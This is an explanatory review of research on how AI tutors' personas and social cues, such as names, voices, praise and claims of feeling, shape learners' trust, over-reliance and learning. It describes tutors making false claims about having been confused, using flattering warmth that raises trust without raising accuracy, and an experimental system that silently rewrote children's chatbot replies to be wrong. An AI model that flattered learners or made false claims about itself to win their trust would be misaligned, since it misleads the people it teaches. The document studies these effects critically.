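# How the Persona and Social Cues of AI Tutors Affect Learners' Trust and Over-Reliance

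## What social cues in a tutor are, and how trust and reliance are measured

An AI tutor is a teaching program that can converse freely because it runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Most AI tutors also have some human features, such as a name, a voice, the use of "I", or praise for effort. Researchers call these features social cues, and the character they create together is the tutor's persona. Social cues predate language models. From the 1990s on, teaching software often included an on-screen character, or pedagogical agent, that explained the material, usually from a script. Unlike a script, which contains only its author's mistakes, a language model can make a new mistake in any reply, worded as fluently as its correct answers. It therefore matters much more now whether a friendly manner makes learners readier to believe what a tutor tells them.

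Suppose a learner, Maya, asks two AI tutors for the acceleration of a ball at the top of its flight. Both run on the same model and reply, word for word, that the acceleration is zero because the ball has stopped for an instant. This is a common mistake. Gravity keeps pulling, so the acceleration is 9.8 metres per second squared downwards throughout the flight. One tutor is a plain text box. The other is called Sam and has a face and a pleasant voice. Sam also tells Maya that this is a great question and that it used to find the topic confusing too.

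Although the physics is identical, Maya may enjoy the lesson with Sam more and stay for another problem. She may rate Sam as more trustworthy. She may also be more likely to write "zero" in her exercise book, and to believe it a week later. Any of these could happen without the others, so each needs its own measure.

### Kinds of social cue

There is no single agreed list of social cues. *A Taxonomy of Social Cues for Conversational Agents* (Feine, Gnewuch and colleagues, 2019) sorts them by channel into verbal, visual, auditory and invisible (such as the time a reply takes). For tutors, splitting the verbal cues further is useful and gives five groups: appearance, voice, wording, role, and claims of feeling or identity.

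Appearance covers the face, body, gestures and expressions of an on-screen character. Voice covers whether the tutor speaks at all and how natural it sounds. Experimenters can vary the voice without changing the tutor's other features. *How we trust, perceive, and learn from virtual humans* (Chiou, Schroeder and Craig, 2020) compared three female voices for the same on-screen character: a low-quality speech synthesiser, a high-quality one, and a recorded human.

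Wording is the largest group of social cues and the hardest to remove, since a tutor that converses has to use words. In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 395 chatbot outputs from 50 research papers, news stories and social media posts. They found 19 types of expression that can lead readers to anthropomorphize the software, or attribute human traits, feelings or intentions to it. Some are obvious, such as expressions of emotion or friendship, but hedges like "maybe" and "not quite sure" also seem human because they suggest a speaker who knows the limits of its own knowledge. Hedges can also warn a learner that an answer may be wrong, so a designer who removed all human-like wording would remove some useful warnings too.

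A tutor can take the role of expert, mentor or fellow student. Most older research on trust in machines concerned equipment that an operator supervises. Chiou, Schroeder and Craig point out that a tutor may instead be a peer or mentor, and a learner is in a poor position to supervise a mentor. Role presumably also affects how often learners expect the tutor to be wrong, since people don't expect a classmate to be right every time.

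The last group is claims about what the tutor is and feels, such as Sam's remark about having once been confused. These claims are usually false, or at least impossible to check. DeVrio and colleagues cite an earlier set of rules for dialogue systems that would forbid most of them, including claims to be human or to have a body, relationships, opinions or emotions. An experimenter can vary the tutor's stated identity while keeping everything else constant. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students had one session with what they believed was a human tutor and one with what they believed was an AI. The same human tutor gave the feedback both times, following the same protocol. Median ratings of enjoyment and relatedness were higher under the human label, though no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some students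 also reported writing casually to the "human" and in a clipped, transactional way to the "AI". So a label can change how learners write to a tutor as well as how they rate the session.

Real AI tutors seldom differ from one another in only one cue. Sam differs from the text box in all five ways, except perhaps role, so comparing the two could not show which difference mattered. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, stress that names, voices and conversational turn-taking are deliberate design choices, which is a reason to study each one separately. Many of these choices are meant to convey warmth, which is how friendly and well-meaning a speaker seems, as distinct from how competent.

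### Trust, reliance and true belief

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Maya's case fits reasonably well because she does not know the answer and could lose a mark or pick up a false belief. Many experiments fit less well. A volunteer who watches a five-minute lesson and earns course credit whatever they learn is hardly vulnerable, so such a study may elicit little trust in this sense.

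Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behavior. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence all affect whether trust leads to reliance. Maya might distrust the text box but copy its answer because her homework is due in ten minutes, or trust Sam completely but still do the problem herself because she likes physics.

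A person's trust in a system should match how reliable the system is, which is called trust calibration. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground, while some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also want trust to have resolution, meaning that it rises and falls with real differences in capability, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions. A learner who rightly trusts a tutor's algebra and rightly doubts its reading of diagrams has highly specific trust. A learner who feels the same mild confidence in everything may be well calibrated on average and still not know which answers to check.

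Belief accuracy is how much of what the learner believes after the session is true. It depends on the tutor's reliability, the learner's reliance, and what the learner could have worked out alone. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct answers. A learner who rejects everything the tutor says avoids all of its errors but may finish with very few true beliefs.

### Two things people mean by over-reliance

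Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is usually defined as either adopting a wrong output or delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. In ordinary office work, the two often lead to the same bad result. In education, delegation can be undesirable even when the output is correct, because the purpose of an exercise is rarely to get the answer.

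If Maya writes "zero", she has accepted a wrong answer that a more accurate tutor would not have given her. If the tutor is never wrong but she asks it for every step of every problem, her homework will be perfect, but she will have practised nothing. Greater accuracy would not fix this, and could make it worse by giving her less reason to stop and think. Ibrahim and colleagues draw a related distinction between over-reliance in a single instance and overdependence, a lasting habit of substituting the system for one's own judgement and learning. They add that each can arise without the other.

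Qadir and Mumtaz describe students who did better while practising with generative AI, but then scored 17% worse on an exam without it than peers who had never used it. The students' practice scores would not have revealed this harm.

A persona can affect the two kinds of over-reliance differently. An encouraging tutor that keeps telling Maya to try the next line herself might make her trust its answers more but hand over less of the work. A study that reports an effect on "over-reliance" without specifying which kind is therefore hard to use.

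### Questionnaires about trust and persona

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. The most common questionnaire is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Researchers usually reverse the scores on the five distrust items and then average all twelve.

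Researchers who study tutors replace the word "system" in the scale. In *Trusting and Learning From Virtual Humans that Correct Common Misconceptions*, Schroeder, Chiou and colleagues (2023) gave the scale twice, once with "instructor" and once with "information" in its place. The two scores correlated at 0.49, so trust in the instructor and trust in what it said were related but far from identical. A study of personas that measures only one of them could miss an effect on the other.

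The scale has known weaknesses. In *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of questionnaires for research on people and robots, reviewers give the scale's construction 46% on their checklist. They object that the original paper never defines trust, and that its developers tested single words and then turned them into statements without explaining how. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019), investigated whether the survey biases the answers, and Schroeder and colleagues shuffled the items as a precaution. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and found that the answers fitted two separate factors rather than a single line from distrust to trust. This makes a single average ambiguous. A learner who marks 6 on all twelve statements, confident and wary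 at once, averages 4.3 after the distrust items are reversed, close to the 4 of a learner who marks 4 throughout and has no opinion.

The Agent Persona Instrument is a more specialised tool for on-screen tutors. Ryu and Baylor (2005), in *The Psychometric Structure of Pedagogical Agent Persona*, derived four subscales from students' ratings: how credible the character was, how well it facilitated learning, how engaging it was and how human-like it was. They grouped these under two broader impressions, how useful the character was as a source of information and how pleasant and human it was to deal with. Schroeder, Yang and colleagues (2018) revised the instrument in *The influence of learners' perceptions of virtual humans on learning transfer*. The new version has 25 statements rated on a five-point scale, ten about facilitating learning and five for each of the other subscales.

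The four subscales measure different things. In the 2023 experiment by Schroeder, Chiou and colleagues, the character averaged 3.6 for credibility and 2.0 for being human-like, so learners can find a tutor believable without finding it lifelike. None of the subscales measures trust, though credibility comes close, and none measures learning.

### Watching what learners do

To measure how often learners accept wrong answers, researchers usually plant errors at known points and count how many learners fail to reject. They also need to count how often learners reject correct answers, because otherwise a learner who doubts everything would seem to have excellent judgement.

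*EduPanel* (2026) reports both how often experts objected to an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and how often they revised their own. The researchers had falsified some of the AI's ratings. The experts caught 44% of these planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They revised their own ratings about as rarely after a planted error (21% of the time) as after a correct output (17%). People can evidently notice that something is wrong and not act on it, which is one more reason to record their final answer as well as their opinion.

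The meaning of a count of errors caught depends on how the errors were introduced. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students configured their own chatbots, and a separate model graded each configuration for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be materially wrong while keeping its fluency and style. The students had no sign that this was happening and could not turn it off. This is a clever way to expose children to plausible errors during real work, but weaker configurations produced more errors, so a simple count of errors caught would not compare children fairly.

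Even a clean count of agreement may include cases where Maya already thought the same as the tutor. To separate these out, researchers have her answer first, show her the tutor's answer, and let her answer again. They then report how often people switch to the tutor's answer or, for numerical questions, the "weight of advice", which is the fraction of the distance from their first answer to the tutor's that they move. If Maya guesses 40, the tutor says 60 and she settles on 55, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75.

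Another sign of reliance is whether learners check the tutor's answers, for example by opening the source, asking a follow-up question or redoing the sum. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance with little checking may signal a problem even when the answers are right. Researchers can measure checking from ordinary usage logs, without planting errors. This evidence is only suggestive, because a learner who already knows the material has little reason to check.

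Of the measures here, only a later test without the tutor can show whether a learner let the tutor do the thinking. It needs a comparison group that studied some other way, and ideally questions on both retention (remembering what the tutor taught) and transfer (using it on new problems). To measure belief accuracy, the test must also cover the points the tutor got wrong. For example, an exam with no question about the top of the ball's flight can't show what Maya believes about it.

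### Why a trust score cannot show over-reliance

A trust questionnaire doesn't measure whether learners accept wrong answers, because it records neither what the learner did nor whether the tutor was right. Two learners can both average 6 out of 7 on the questionnaire even if one's tutor is right 99% of the time and the other's is right 60% of the time.

Trust ratings may not identify people who miss a model's errors, because someone who doesn't notice an error has no reason to lower their rating. *Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 paper, tested this by showing people a model's chain-of-thought explanations with mistakes inserted. Participants who spotted the flaw reported much less trust, while those who missed it reported nearly as much trust as people gave to sound reasoning.

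Scores on the scale help predict whether people intend to follow an AI system's recommendations. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), statistical models that included these scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions, and the scores dropped, as they should, when the researchers described a less trustworthy system. But the participants only read short descriptions of self-driving cars and phone-plan assistants and said what they would do, so the study did not measure actual reliance. Behaviour alone is not an adequate measure of trust either, because people may rely on a system without trusting it, as Chiou, Schroeder and Craig observe. If a warm persona raises trust scores, the effect may be harmful, harmless or beneficial, depending on which answers the learners now accept that they used to reject.

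### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows the dependence. Suppose the tutor is right with probability *r*. Learners either accept its answer as their own or reject it and work the problem alone, getting it right 40% of the time. With a plain persona, they accept 95% of the tutor's right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. With a warm persona, they accept 99% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones.

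A learner can finish with the correct answer in three ways: by accepting a right answer, by rejecting a right answer and then solving the problem anyway, or by rejecting a wrong answer and solving the problem. Adding these up gives:

Plain: *r* × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.4) + (1 − *r*) × 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.97*r* + 0.06(1 − *r*)

Warm: *r* × (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.4) + (1 − *r*) × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.994*r* + 0.02(1 − *r*)

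| Tutor is right (*r*) | Final accuracy, plain persona | Final accuracy, warm persona |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.5% | 50.7% |
| 62.5% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| 90% | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| 99.9% | 96.9% | 99.3% |

The extra trust harms learners when the tutor's reliability is below 62.5% and helps them when it is above. It helps even though the warm persona makes learners less discerning at every level of reliability, shrinking the gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers from ten percentage points to four. At *r* = 90%, learners accept 9.5 wrong answers per hundred problems instead of 8.5, yet their overall accuracy improves. The warm persona would therefore look harmful in an experiment that counted only accepted errors and beneficial in one that counted only final scores.

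The break-even point is also higher for learners who know the subject better, because they are more likely to give up a correct answer when they defer to the tutor. If the learner could solve 80% of the problems alone and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the warm persona would do harm whenever the tutor was right less than about 91% of the time.

Where real tutors fall on this scale depends on the subject and the model. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. They found factual errors in five of the 3,617 messages it drafted, or 0.1%. This is not quite the same as *r*, because some messages, such as those asking pupils to explain their thinking, contain little that could be wrong. Still, it suggests that in some school mathematics the risk of accepting wrong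 answers is small, and that the larger worry is pupils letting the tutor think for them, which this calculation leaves out.

The calculation also assumes that the persona affects the learner but not the model's accuracy. If instructions to be warm lowered *r* from 90% to 88%, final accuracy with the warm persona would be 87.7%, just below the plain tutor's 87.9%.

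## Theories of why social cues might change learning and trust

Sam's friendliness might make Maya work harder at her physics, but it might also distract her or make her more likely to believe that the acceleration is zero. The theories that predict these effects come from separate fields. Educational psychologists have mostly studied whether an on-screen character helps people learn, and have assumed that the lesson is correct. Automation researchers have studied whether people believe machines too readily, and have paid less attention to learning.

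### Responding to a machine as if to a person

The best-known theory, "computers are social actors", is that people apply social rules to machines without thinking. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, drew on 35 studies to argue for it. A cue such as speech, which for nearly all of human history came only from people, sets off an automatic response that evolved for dealing with people. The user then follows a social rule, such as politeness, while knowing that the machine has no feelings. Users can treat the machine as a tool, but Reeves and Nass say this takes effort and tends not to happen when people are tired or distracted. If so, a learner should respond more socially to an AI tutor when tired than when rested.

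One of the founding experiments, published in 1994, used a desktop computer as a tutor. It taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching. It had no face or voice and never called itself "I". Students who then rated it on the same machine gave it 5.6 on average, while those who used a different machine gave it 4.5, as if the first group were being polite to it. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups.

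Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. She also acknowledges that her participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and so been polite to both. The original result, from ten people per group, may also have greatly overstated the effect.

It is therefore uncertain how well the theory fits AI tutors. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that it should apply to chatbots, because they are still emerging and give richer social cues than desktop computers. But participants in *One size fits all?* (2026) treated robots less considerately than people treat other humans. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) also cites earlier work suggesting that users may develop separate social scripts for machines as they gain experience. A student who has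 grown up with chatbots might then expect Sam to behave like other chatbots rather than like a teacher.

Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, object that the original theory lacks explicit, testable propositions. Their revision ranks the cues and predicts that a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice or a humanlike shape is each enough to produce a social response, while the effect of language depends on how it is used. It also predicts that responsiveness is enough, so a text-only tutor that answers what the learner has just said could still produce a social response.

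The theory that learners apply social rules to AI tutors doesn't specify which rules they apply. People treat a teacher differently from a salesman, for example. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers and thought a "specialist" television set provided better content than a "generalist" one. Learners might likewise give a tutor unearned trust because it is called a "physics expert". Politeness is less worrying because a learner could tell a tutor that its explanation was helpful without believing it. But politeness could distort measurements of trust. If the 1994 politeness result holds for chatbots, a tutor that administers its own trust questionnaire will get flattering answers.

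Nass and Moon deny that anthropomorphism explains their results. Reeves and Nass use the word for a mistaken belief that an object is human, which is rare. In the looser sense of attributing some human traits, it is common, and Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo set out a theory of when it happens in *On seeing human* (2007). It has three factors:

- **Elicited agent knowledge.** People know far more about humans than about machines, so they explain a machine by analogy with humans unless they have a better account to hand.
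- **Effectance motivation.** They do this more when they want to understand and predict what the machine will do.
- **Sociality motivation.** They also do it more when they want company.

This theory predicts that the same persona will affect learners differently. Sam should seem most human to a lonely learner who knows little about language models and is trying to make sense of Sam's behaviour. An average over a whole class could hide a large effect on a few such learners. *Who Sees Human?* (2010), by the same three researchers, reports that a person's general tendency to anthropomorphize predicts how much they trust an agent. This finding helps identify who is likely to trust Sam, but it does not show that giving a tutor a face would raise anyone's trust.

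The two theories also imply different remedies. If social responses are automatic, reminding Maya that Sam is software should do little, because she already knows. If she thinks of Sam as a person because she lacks a better explanation for its behavior, teaching her how a language model produces its answers should help.

### More effort, or more to attend to

Social agency theory, which concerns learning, grew partly out of a suggestion by Roxana Moreno, then a graduate student, that conversational wording would improve an online science lesson. Her supervisor, Richard Mayer, recalls in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Cognitive Theory of Multimedia Learning* (2024) that he thought the idea preposterous until a series of experiments confirmed it.

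According to the theory, a social cue such as the word "you" or a human voice leads the learner to treat the lesson as a conversation with a partner. Because she feels that the instructor is working with her, she tries harder to understand. She picks out the relevant material, organises it and connects it with what she already knows. This should help her most on transfer questions.

In *Social cues in multimedia learning* (2003), Mayer, Sobko and Mautone had learners watch a narrated animation about lightning. Learners did better on transfer tests when the voice was human rather than synthesised, and also when the accent was standard rather than foreign. Results on retention were mixed. The theory predicts the advantage on transfer, but the accent result fits less well because a foreign accent is just as human as a standard one. Listeners may have found the foreign accent harder to follow,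 or been prejudiced against it. The experiments measured test scores and ratings of the speaker but not effort, so the crucial middle step in the theory, that social cues make learners try harder, is an inference.

Cognitive load theory gives a reason to expect the opposite result. Working memory can handle only a few pieces of information at once, so anything irrelevant on the screen uses capacity the lesson needs. Mayer distinguishes three demands on this capacity: extraneous processing, which doesn't serve the lesson's goal; essential processing, which is needed to take in the material; and generative processing, which is needed to make sense of it.

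Suppose, for illustration, that Maya has ten units of mental capacity and that watching an animated character uses two. An easy lesson that needs five units for essential processing leaves her three to make sense of the material, and a friendly character may motivate her to use them. A hard lesson that needs eight leaves her none, even if the character makes her keener to understand. The theory therefore predicts that a distracting character does most harm when the material is difficult or fast. It also predicts that simpler characters work better, and the meta-analysis *Effectiveness of multimedia pedagogical agents predicted by diverse theories* (2021) found that flat characters tended to help more than three-dimensional ones. In a text-only tutor, the extra load would come from chatter, such as a remark that Sam once found the topic confusing, which Maya has to read before she gets to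 the physics.

Mayer's framework is hard to refute because it allows a character both to increase learners' effort and to add to their cognitive load. If a character makes no difference to test scores, it may have had no effect, or the two effects may have cancelled out. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by varying the difficulty of the lesson or by measuring effort and distraction directly.

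*The Cognitive-Affective-Social Theory of Learning in digital Environments (CASTLE)* (Schneider, Beege and colleagues, 2021) tries to combine these theories. In this model, social cues activate social schemata, the organised knowledge that people have about how others think and behave. This triggers social processes that affect how learners select, organise, integrate and later retrieve information. These processes also affect, and are affected by, motivation, emotion and learners' monitoring of their own thinking. More cues and stronger cues should have a larger effect, as should video or interactive lessons compared with plain text.

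CASTLE may help explain trust through scripts, which are people's expectations of how a social situation will go. Schneider and colleagues suggest that social cues may activate a script for questioning what someone says or preparing an argument against it. A tutor that plays a classmate with a different opinion might then make a learner more critical, while one that plays a kindly expert might make the learner listen quietly. A persona's role could therefore matter more than how human it looks.

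CASTLE is more useful for identifying possible influences than for making firm predictions. Schneider and colleagues note, for instance, that the sense of another's presence can improve or harm performance, perhaps depending on how complex the task is. The model includes so many interacting processes that almost any result would fit it. None of its hypotheses concerns whether the material is true.

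### Judging whether to believe the tutor

In their human-factors account, Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base trust. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the task. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether that fits what the user wants. Maya could trust Sam because its last ten answers were right, because its method looks sound, or because it seems designed to help her do well.

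A friendly manner mainly affects what learners believe about a tutor's purpose. When Sam praises Maya's question and sympathises with her confusion, she may conclude that it is on her side. With a human tutor, this inference is reasonable but fallible, since someone who takes trouble over a student often does mean well. Friendliness is weaker evidence of good intentions in a language model, which can easily produce friendly sentences whenever its designers want them. Even if Sam's designers do mean well, Sam can still be wrong about gravity.

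The gap between purpose and performance matters most when the learner has little evidence about performance. A factory operator may soon see that a controller has failed, but Maya came to Sam because she doesn't know the physics, so she may not be able to tell a wrong answer from a right one. Until somebody marks her work, she may have to judge Sam mostly by Sam's manner.

How much a cue should affect her belief is a matter of simple probability. Suppose a tutor is right with probability *r*, and that a cue appears in a fraction *a* of its right answers and a fraction *b* of its wrong ones. When the cue appears, the probability that the answer is right is:

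*ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*)

If Sam says "great question" equally often whether it is right or wrong, then *a* equals *b* and the formula reduces to *r*, so the praise should not change Maya's confidence. Like praise, hedges make Sam sound human, but they can also help Maya decide which answers to check. Suppose Sam is right 90% of the time, and hedges in 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 13 will contain a hedge, and 9 of those will be right. A hedged answer is right only 69% of the time, compared with 93% for an unhedged one.

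The formula applies to answers from a single tutor. Across products, polish might be weak evidence of accuracy, since a company that can afford a beautiful voice may also afford a better model. But if making a model warmer makes it less accurate, polish might instead be a sign of lower accuracy.

People misjudge how well automated aids perform even when the aids have no persona. Qadir and Mumtaz describe research on automation bias in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed it when it was wrong. Qadir and Mumtaz also describe algorithm aversion, in which people who see an algorithm and a human make the same mistake lose confidence faster in the algorithm. A human-like persona might soften this reaction, so Maya might forgive Sam for an error that would have made her abandon the text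 box.

Communication researchers have studied the same problem for longer, under the name of source credibility. On their account, an audience judges a speaker's expertise and trustworthiness, and these judgements affect how far it accepts the message. The judgements matter most when listeners lack the knowledge or motivation to assess the argument. A persona could affect either judgement, because an expert role suggests expertise and warmth suggests good intentions.

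In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to sources of high or low credibility. One article, on whether atomic submarines were feasible, carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students learned roughly the same number of facts from either source. The credible source changed their opinions more at first, but this difference had disappeared four weeks later. A persona might likewise change what learners believe without changing how much they remember, and an experiment that tests learners only immediately could make the effect seem more lasting than it is.

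Source credibility is a judgment about the speaker, so higher credibility should make learners more likely to accept everything the speaker says, right or wrong. Better understanding of the subject should instead make them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

### Where the predictions conflict

The table shows what each theory implies about adding social cues to a tutor without changing its answers. Most of these theories were not written about tutors that make mistakes, so the last column is largely inference.

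| Theory | Motivation | Learning from correct answers | Trust | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers as social actors | Higher, because social interaction is familiar and enjoyable | No direct prediction | Depends on the social role the tutor fills | Learners may agree out of politeness without believing |
| Social agency theory | Higher, with more effort to understand | Better, especially on transfer | No direct prediction | Unclear |
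| Three-factor theory | No direct prediction | No direct prediction | Higher in learners who see the tutor as human | Higher in those same learners |
| Cognitive load theory | No direct prediction | Worse, especially in hard lessons | No direct prediction | Higher, because learners have less attention for spotting errors |
| CASTLE | Usually higher | Usually better | No direct prediction | Lower if the cues prompt debate, otherwise unclear |
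| Performance, process and purpose | No direct prediction | No direct prediction | Higher through purpose, until errors become visible | Higher, until errors become visible |
| Source credibility | No direct prediction | Little change in what learners remember | Higher | Higher, especially among learners who cannot judge the answer |

The most important conflict seems to be that social agency theory predicts Maya will try harder with Sam, while the accounts of over-trust predict she will check its answers less. Lombard and Xu cite a related finding that people felt less responsible for a task when they worked with a humanlike robot than with a machinelike one.

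Both predictions could be right, because trying to understand an answer is different from checking whether it is true. Schneider and colleagues link people's social responses to machines with the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that conversation depends on cooperation. In Grice's account, a cooperative listener assumes that the speaker is trying to be relevant, clear and truthful. The sense of partnership that makes Maya work at Sam's explanation may therefore also discourage her from doubting it. She may work out her own reasons for the false claim that a ball has no acceleration at the instant it stops, which would make her mistaken understanding more coherent.

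A transfer question would reveal this. If Maya were asked for a pendulum's acceleration at the end of its swing, where it also stops for an instant, her deeper processing would lead her to apply Sam's error to the new problem and answer zero, which is wrong.

To test the theories against each other, researchers could randomly assign learners to a warm or a plain tutor that gives identical answers, a few of them wrong. They would record what learners believed before and after each answer and whether the learners checked it. Later, without the tutor, learners would take transfer questions based on both the correct and the wrong answers. If warmth makes learners work harder both to understand answers and to check them, those with the warm tutor should do better on both sets of questions. If it makes them work harder to understand but check less, they should do better on questions based on correct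 answers and worse on those based on wrong ones. If it only makes the tutor more credible, they should accept more answers, both correct and wrong, but show no sign of deeper understanding.

Distraction would tend to lower scores on both sets, and extra time or an easier lesson should reduce this effect. Extra time should help less if the learner sees no reason to doubt the tutor. Time on task alone would be weak evidence for either explanation, because Maya could spend the same five minutes testing Sam's answer or persuading herself that it was right.

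## Experiments on learning and motivation with on-screen tutors

In most experiments with on-screen characters, a computer gives a short lesson to two groups, adding a social cue for only one of them, and everyone takes a test at the end. The lessons contain no planted errors, so the experiments cannot show whether learners would notice if a tutor taught them something false.

### The persona effect

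One of the most influential early experiments, *The Persona Effect* (Lester, Converse and colleagues, 1997), tested an animated insect called Herman the Bug on 100 middle-school pupils (average age 12). In a program called Design-A-Plant, the pupils assembled roots, stems and leaves into a plant that could survive in a given environment. Low light, for instance, calls for large leaves. Herman stayed on screen throughout the roughly hour-long session, introducing each problem, congratulating pupils on correct choices and celebrating finished plants by skiing or bungee jumping.

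Herman came in five versions, each used by 20 pupils, that looked and sounded the same but gave different advice. One explained principles in speech ("Remember that small leaves are struck by less sunlight"), and another added animations to the spoken principles. A third told pupils exactly what to choose, a fourth combined these kinds of advice, and a "muted" version gave none. Afterwards the pupils answered 18 questions about the program and about Herman, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, they rated Herman's help with mistakes 4.6, the believability of its advice 4.5, and their wish for its help with homework 4.3. Lester and colleagues concluded that the mere presence of a lifelike character, even an inexpressive one, can have a strong positive effect on how students perceive their learning experience. They named this the persona effect.

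The ratings cannot support that conclusion, because no group used Design-A-Plant without Herman. Twelve-year-olds who had volunteered to spend an hour on a plant-building game might have rated it just as entertaining without him. Lester and colleagues took precautions against flattery, such as giving the pupils privacy while they answered, but these do not replace a comparison group. They proposed a version without an agent as a follow-up.

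The experiment did vary Herman's advice. Scores on a 13-question test rose most among pupils whose Herman explained principles, and less among those who got only direct instructions or no advice. The pupils' opinions of Herman did not follow the same pattern. Those with the muted version, which explained almost nothing, rated the usefulness of its advice at 4.5, close to full marks, against 4.1 from those whom Herman told exactly what to choose. They also found its advice more believable (4.4 against 3.9). The muted Herman did name the right choice for plant parts that had no bearing on the problem, so the pupils may have been rating that advice.

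Later studies also found only a weak link between what learners think of a character and how much they learn from it. *The influence of learners' perceptions of virtual humans on learning transfer* sorted learners into two groups by how they perceived the agent, and the grouping explained only a small part of the variation in their transfer scores. An earlier analysis by some of the same researchers, summarised in *How we trust, perceive, and learn from virtual humans*, found that the four ratings on the Agent Persona Instrument influenced one another but did not significantly influence learning.

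### Hearing a tutor and seeing one

Moreno, Mayer and colleagues (2001) varied whether students could see an on-screen tutor and, separately, whether they heard its words or read them. The tutor was a fictional character in one experiment and a video of a human face in another. In both, students who heard the words did better on retention and problem-solving than students who read them, but seeing the tutor made no difference to their scores.

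Even the advantage of speech over written text may have little to do with the tutor's social presence. Learners who listen to an explanation can keep looking at a diagram instead of switching between it and a caption. Any intelligible voice should provide this benefit, so researchers have to compare one voice with another to find out whether a voice also works as a social cue.

In two experiments in 2005, Atkinson, Mayer and Merrill compared a human voice with a synthesised one. According to *Reconsidering the Voice Principle with Non-native Language Speakers* (2019), learners who heard the human voice scored higher in both experiments, on problems similar to those in the lesson and on less similar ones. They also rated the speaker higher, by 0.76 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.83 in the other. Researchers usually write differences in this unit as *d* or, with a small correction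 for sample size, *g*. About 0.2 is usually called small and 0.8 large. Mayer later put the average learning advantage of a human voice at *d* = 0.74 across five experiments. An effect of that size would move a learner from the middle of the class to about the 77th percentile.

The synthesised voices in those experiments were crude by later standards. In 2017 Craig and Schroeder compared a human recording with two speech engines, one typical of the early 2000s and one modern. Retention did not differ significantly. On transfer, learners who heard the modern engine scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than those who heard the human voice and 0.41 higher than those who heard the old engine.

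Improvements in synthetic speech don't explain the two figures very well, although Craig and Schroeder suggest that the original effect may have depended on the technology of its day. If the modern voice led the human by 0.54 and the old engine by 0.41, the human voice did no better than the old engine, and perhaps slightly worse. If old technology had caused the original effect, the human voice should still have beaten the old engine. Perhaps listeners had grown used to synthetic speech by 2017, or the human recording was dull, or the early results were partly luck.

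Other experiments have also failed to reproduce the effect. Craig and Schroeder got similar results when they repeated the comparison with no character on the screen. *How we trust, perceive, and learn from virtual humans* found that the choice among three voices affected learners' trust but had no significant effect on their learning. *Reconsidering the Voice Principle with Non-native Language Speakers* compared a modern synthetic voice with a lively and a flat human voice among 172 non-native English speakers. The voice made no significant difference to what they remembered. They rated the flat human voice above the synthetic one on four of seven scales, possibly because lively intonation is harder to follow in a foreign language.

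*What Works with Multimedia Instruction* (Mayer, 2025) still lists voice among its principles for designing lessons. The newer experiments make that principle hard to defend as a rule about human versus synthetic speech, though an unpleasant or hard-to-understand voice could still interfere with learning.

### Gesture and gaze

In 2012 Mayer and DaPra varied both voice and gesture. Some learners saw a character that gestured, moved its eyes and body, changed expression and matched its lips to its words, while others saw a much stiffer one. With a human voice, the livelier character led to better transfer. With a machine voice, it made no significant difference. Mayer and DaPra suggested that the machine voice acted as a negative social cue and cancelled the benefit of the movement. If so, the gestures might help again with a voice as good as those Craig and Schroeder tested five years later.

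Gestures can also help for a less social reason, by showing learners where to look, as when a character points at the left ventricle while talking about it. In *Fostering multimedia learning of science*, Dunsworth and Atkinson taught students about the heart and circulation using on-screen text, narration, or narration with an animated character. They concluded that a character can foster learning if it coordinates its speech with its gaze and pointing.

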